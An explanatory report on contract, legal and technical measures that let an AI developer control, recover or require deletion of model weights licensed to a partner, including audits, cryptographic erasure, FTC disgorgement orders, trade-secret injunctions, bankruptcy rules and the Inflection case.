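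OpenAI didn't need to prove a breach by Cursor, because their contract let it end the deal after a change of ownership. The same clause is even more important in a license for weights, because without it a rival that buys the partner would also acquire a working copy of the model.

### Why deletion is hard to verify

Returning the weights achieves little, because a partner can copy the file before sending it back. Developers usually ask the partner to delete the weights instead and provide a certificate signed by a senior manager. Facebook relied on such certificates after it learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data through a researcher's quiz app. Cambridge Analytica certified that the data was gone. In 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed, which Cambridge Analytica denied.

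An audit gives the developer better evidence than a certificate of deletion. An auditor can confirm that a file is no longer on a particular server, but can't confirm that no copy exists anywhere. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would fit on a portable drive. Large companies make automatic backups, keep spare copies in several regions and compress models for cheaper hardware, so even an honest partner could overlook some of its own copies.

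Searching for the file's hash finds only exact copies, not versions that someone has fine-tuned or stored with fewer bits per weight. To find those, the auditor would have to open every large file that might contain a model and compare its weights with the original.

Random checks work poorly against deliberate concealment. If a partner has 10,000 storage systems and hides a copy on one of them, an auditor who inspects 500 at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. The chance of finding at least one copy rises to about 14 percent if there are copies on three systems, and to about 92 percent if there are copies on 50. An audit is much more likely to catch a careless partner that left copies on many systems than one employee with a portable drive.

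The developer can make deletion easier by arranging from the start for the weights to leave protected machines only in encrypted form. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. Security engineers call this cryptographic erasure. The auditor still has to check that nobody copied the key or the decrypted weights, but only on a short list of machines.

The developer can also run the behavioral tests for derivative models on the partner's products. These might reveal that the products still answer like the developer's model a year after the supposed deletion. The tests can't detect a copy that the partner keeps in storage or uses only for internal research.

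### Government orders to delete models

The nearest precedents for forced deletion come from the Federal Trade Commission, which has made several companies destroy models built from data they had no right to use, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms derived from Facebook data. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures. A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, covered algorithms built with children's data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its face-recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

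A developer could cite these orders to show that model deletion is an accepted remedy and can extend to models made from the disputed material. But the FTC was protecting consumers whose data had been misused by companies, whereas a licensed partner obtained its weights lawfully. A developer in an ordinary contract dispute can't count on the FTC to step in.

The FTC also had no special way of checking that Everalbum deleted its models. The company had 90 days to delete them and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A private contract can require a similar statement, though lying to a partner usually carries lighter penalties than lying to the government.

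### Trade-secret claims and injunctions

If the partner refuses to delete its copy, the developer can sue for misuse of a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016, protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The partner received the weights under a duty to limit their use, so it probably violates the law if it keeps running them without permission.

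The claim is strongest if the confidentiality terms have no end date. Many contracts let these terms expire a few years after the license, and some courts have held that the information then stops being a trade secret. The developer would also lose its claim over later use if the weights leaked and became widely available. It has to sue within three years of when it discovered the misuse or should have discovered it. The Act doesn't let a court bar people from a new job merely because of what they know.

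Money from a lawsuit wouldn't make a dangerous copy safer, so the developer would want an injunction, a court order for the partner to stop using the weights. American judges normally ask whether money could repair the harm, how an order would affect each side, and what the public interest requires. The developer could argue that nobody can undo an attack with a biological weapon. The partner could reply that hospitals rely on its product and that the developer willingly licensed the same model for years. Waiting months to go to court also makes the developer's warning less convincing.

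Contracts often state that a breach would cause irreparable harm, which may help persuade a judge but doesn't bind one. If the contract sends disputes to private arbitration, it should still allow either side to ask a court for an urgent order. An American injunction works best against a company with offices and bank accounts in the United States, where the court can fine it for disobedience. The court may be unable to enforce the injunction against a foreign affiliate that holds a copy.

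### Warning others or releasing a better model

The developer can warn customers or a regulator that the partner is still running a flawed version, but it needs solid evidence. The license's confidentiality clause may also forbid the disclosure, so the parties should agree on an exception for serious safety problems. Customers may not believe the developer if it competes with the partner, and the partner could sue over a false accusation. A regulator may take longer to act, but if it has authority over the partner, it can issue an order that the partner has to obey.

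The developer can release a better model without help from the partner or a court, and customers may then abandon the old one. This doesn't work if whoever holds the old model wants it for something other than selling it. It also gives the developer a commercial reason to hurry its next release, which could be a bad trade if the new model is more dangerous than the one it replaces.

### When the developer goes bankrupt

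If the developer goes bankrupt in the United States, it or its trustee can reject contracts that are a burden to it. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that a company with a license to use a metal-coating process lost its rights when the bankrupt licensor rejected the license. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. Under that section, a partner whose license is rejected can choose to keep its rights, including any exclusivity, for the rest of the term if it continues to pay royalties.

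Under Section 365(n), the partner keeps those rights only as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy. It can keep using the version it has, but it can't demand new versions, maintenance or safety corrections. The Bankruptcy Code defines intellectual property to include trade secrets as well as copyrighted works, so weights that are still secret probably qualify even if copyright doesn't cover them.

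Letting the partner keep the weights after the developer becomes insolvent is fair to a partner that has built a business on the model, but it leaves nobody responsible for the developer's side of the safety terms. Reports of misuse would go unanswered, and a model that needs new keys might stop working for customers who had done nothing wrong. A trustee may also try to sell the developer's own copy of the weights to the highest bidder. The parties can reduce these risks by naming an independent organization to take over the safety duties and depositing the keys, filters and test results with it while the developer is still solvent.

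If the partner goes bankrupt, the developer can't terminate the license or collect the weights without the court's permission. A clause that ends the license automatically on bankruptcy is often unenforceable. Courts generally don't let a bankrupt company transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright license without the owner's consent. But it's doubtful that copyright covers weights, so the developer can't be sure this rule would let it block a transfer to a buyer it doesn't want.

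### What happened to Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees, but Inflection kept its weights. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's models and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

Inflection survived under a new chief executive, Sean White, who shifted its focus from Pi, its consumer chatbot, to software for businesses. In November 2024 White said that Inflection would no longer compete to build the most advanced models. It still owned everything it had licensed to Microsoft, but without the team that built its models, it could do little to develop them further. Suleyman's new group went on to build Microsoft's MAI models.

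Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger it could review. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a leading laboratory.

OpenAI is in a stronger position than Inflection was because it still has the researchers who can make Microsoft's copies obsolete. A developer can try to keep its staff by forbidding the partner to hire them, but antitrust law limits such bans, and California won't enforce most agreements that keep employees from changing jobs. It may be more practical to end the partner's right to new versions if the partner hires more than a certain share of the research team.

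### How a frozen copy ages

A frozen copy loses commercial value quickly. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 14 to 15 points a year. The table shows a hypothetical partner that received a model with GPT-5's score of 150 and no updates after that. It assumes that the top score rises by 14.5 points a year and that the best open model is always five months, or about 6 points, behind.

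| Time since delivery | Frontier | Best open model | Frozen copy | Copy compared with best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 144 | 150 | 6 points ahead |
| 6 months | 157 | 151 | 150 | 1 point behind |
| 1 year | 164.5 | 158.5 | 150 | 8.5 points behind |
| 2 years | 179 | 173 | 150 | 23 points behind |

After a year, the copy trails the frontier by 14.5 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its price would probably fall before then, once customers could download an equally good model. The open model Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 came out. The partner could slow the decline by training the copy further, but it would then be paying for research that the developer used to do.

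The copy's ability to cause harm doesn't shrink in the same way. If it could guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen when it was delivered, it can still do so two years later. Its safeguards may get weaker, because people discover new jailbreaks and nobody retrains the model to resist them. Better software and training methods can also make old weights more capable.

Other changes can reduce the danger from a frozen copy. Companies may fix the software flaws that the model can exploit. Once open models have the same dangerous skill, the copy adds little risk. These changes don't follow automatically from the copy's age, and a general capability score doesn't show when they will happen.

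Commercial and safety terms therefore need to last for different periods. A ban on competing products could reasonably expire after two or three years, when the old model has little value left. The duties to protect the weights, report thefts and delete copies should last as long as any copy exists.

### What to secure before the first delivery

A partner that wants the model has a reason to accept conditions before delivery. Once it has the model, new conditions would only be a burden. The developer should therefore settle, before delivery, every step that depends on the partner's agreement or on how the partner's machines are set up.

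| Step | What the developer needs before delivery | What it can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Stop updates | A right to suspend delivery | Wait for its delivery duties to end |
| Refuse keys | Encrypted weights and an agreed system for renewing keys | Nothing |
| Terminate for breach | Clear grounds, a short notice period and a change-of-ownership clause | Rely on general contract law |
| Require deletion | A duty that covers backups and derivative models and survives the license | Ask, or sue |
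| Audit | A right of access, and records of every copy from the first day | Seek evidence through a lawsuit |
| Claim trade secrets | Strict secrecy, with no end date | Sue with a weaker case |
| Seek an injunction | Access to a court for urgent orders | Ask a court, and perhaps argue first about arbitration |
| Warn others | An exception to the confidentiality clause | Warn them and risk a lawsuit |
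| Release a better model | Nothing | Release it |

The keys and the records of copies come first because they can't be added effectively after delivery. An encrypted system can't protect weights that the partner has already decrypted, and a list of copies compiled during a dispute will include only those the partner chooses to mention. The contract terms come next because the partner might still agree to some of them after delivery if it wants the next version badly enough. The developer can therefore make each new version conditional on proof that the partner deleted an old one. That bargaining power weakens as the partner learns to build its own models, as Microsoft has.

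The parties can also practice deleting the weights while they are on good terms. In the first year, the partner could delete one old version and let the auditor look for remaining copies. If the auditor finds forgotten backups, the partner can correct its records before it receives a more dangerous model.
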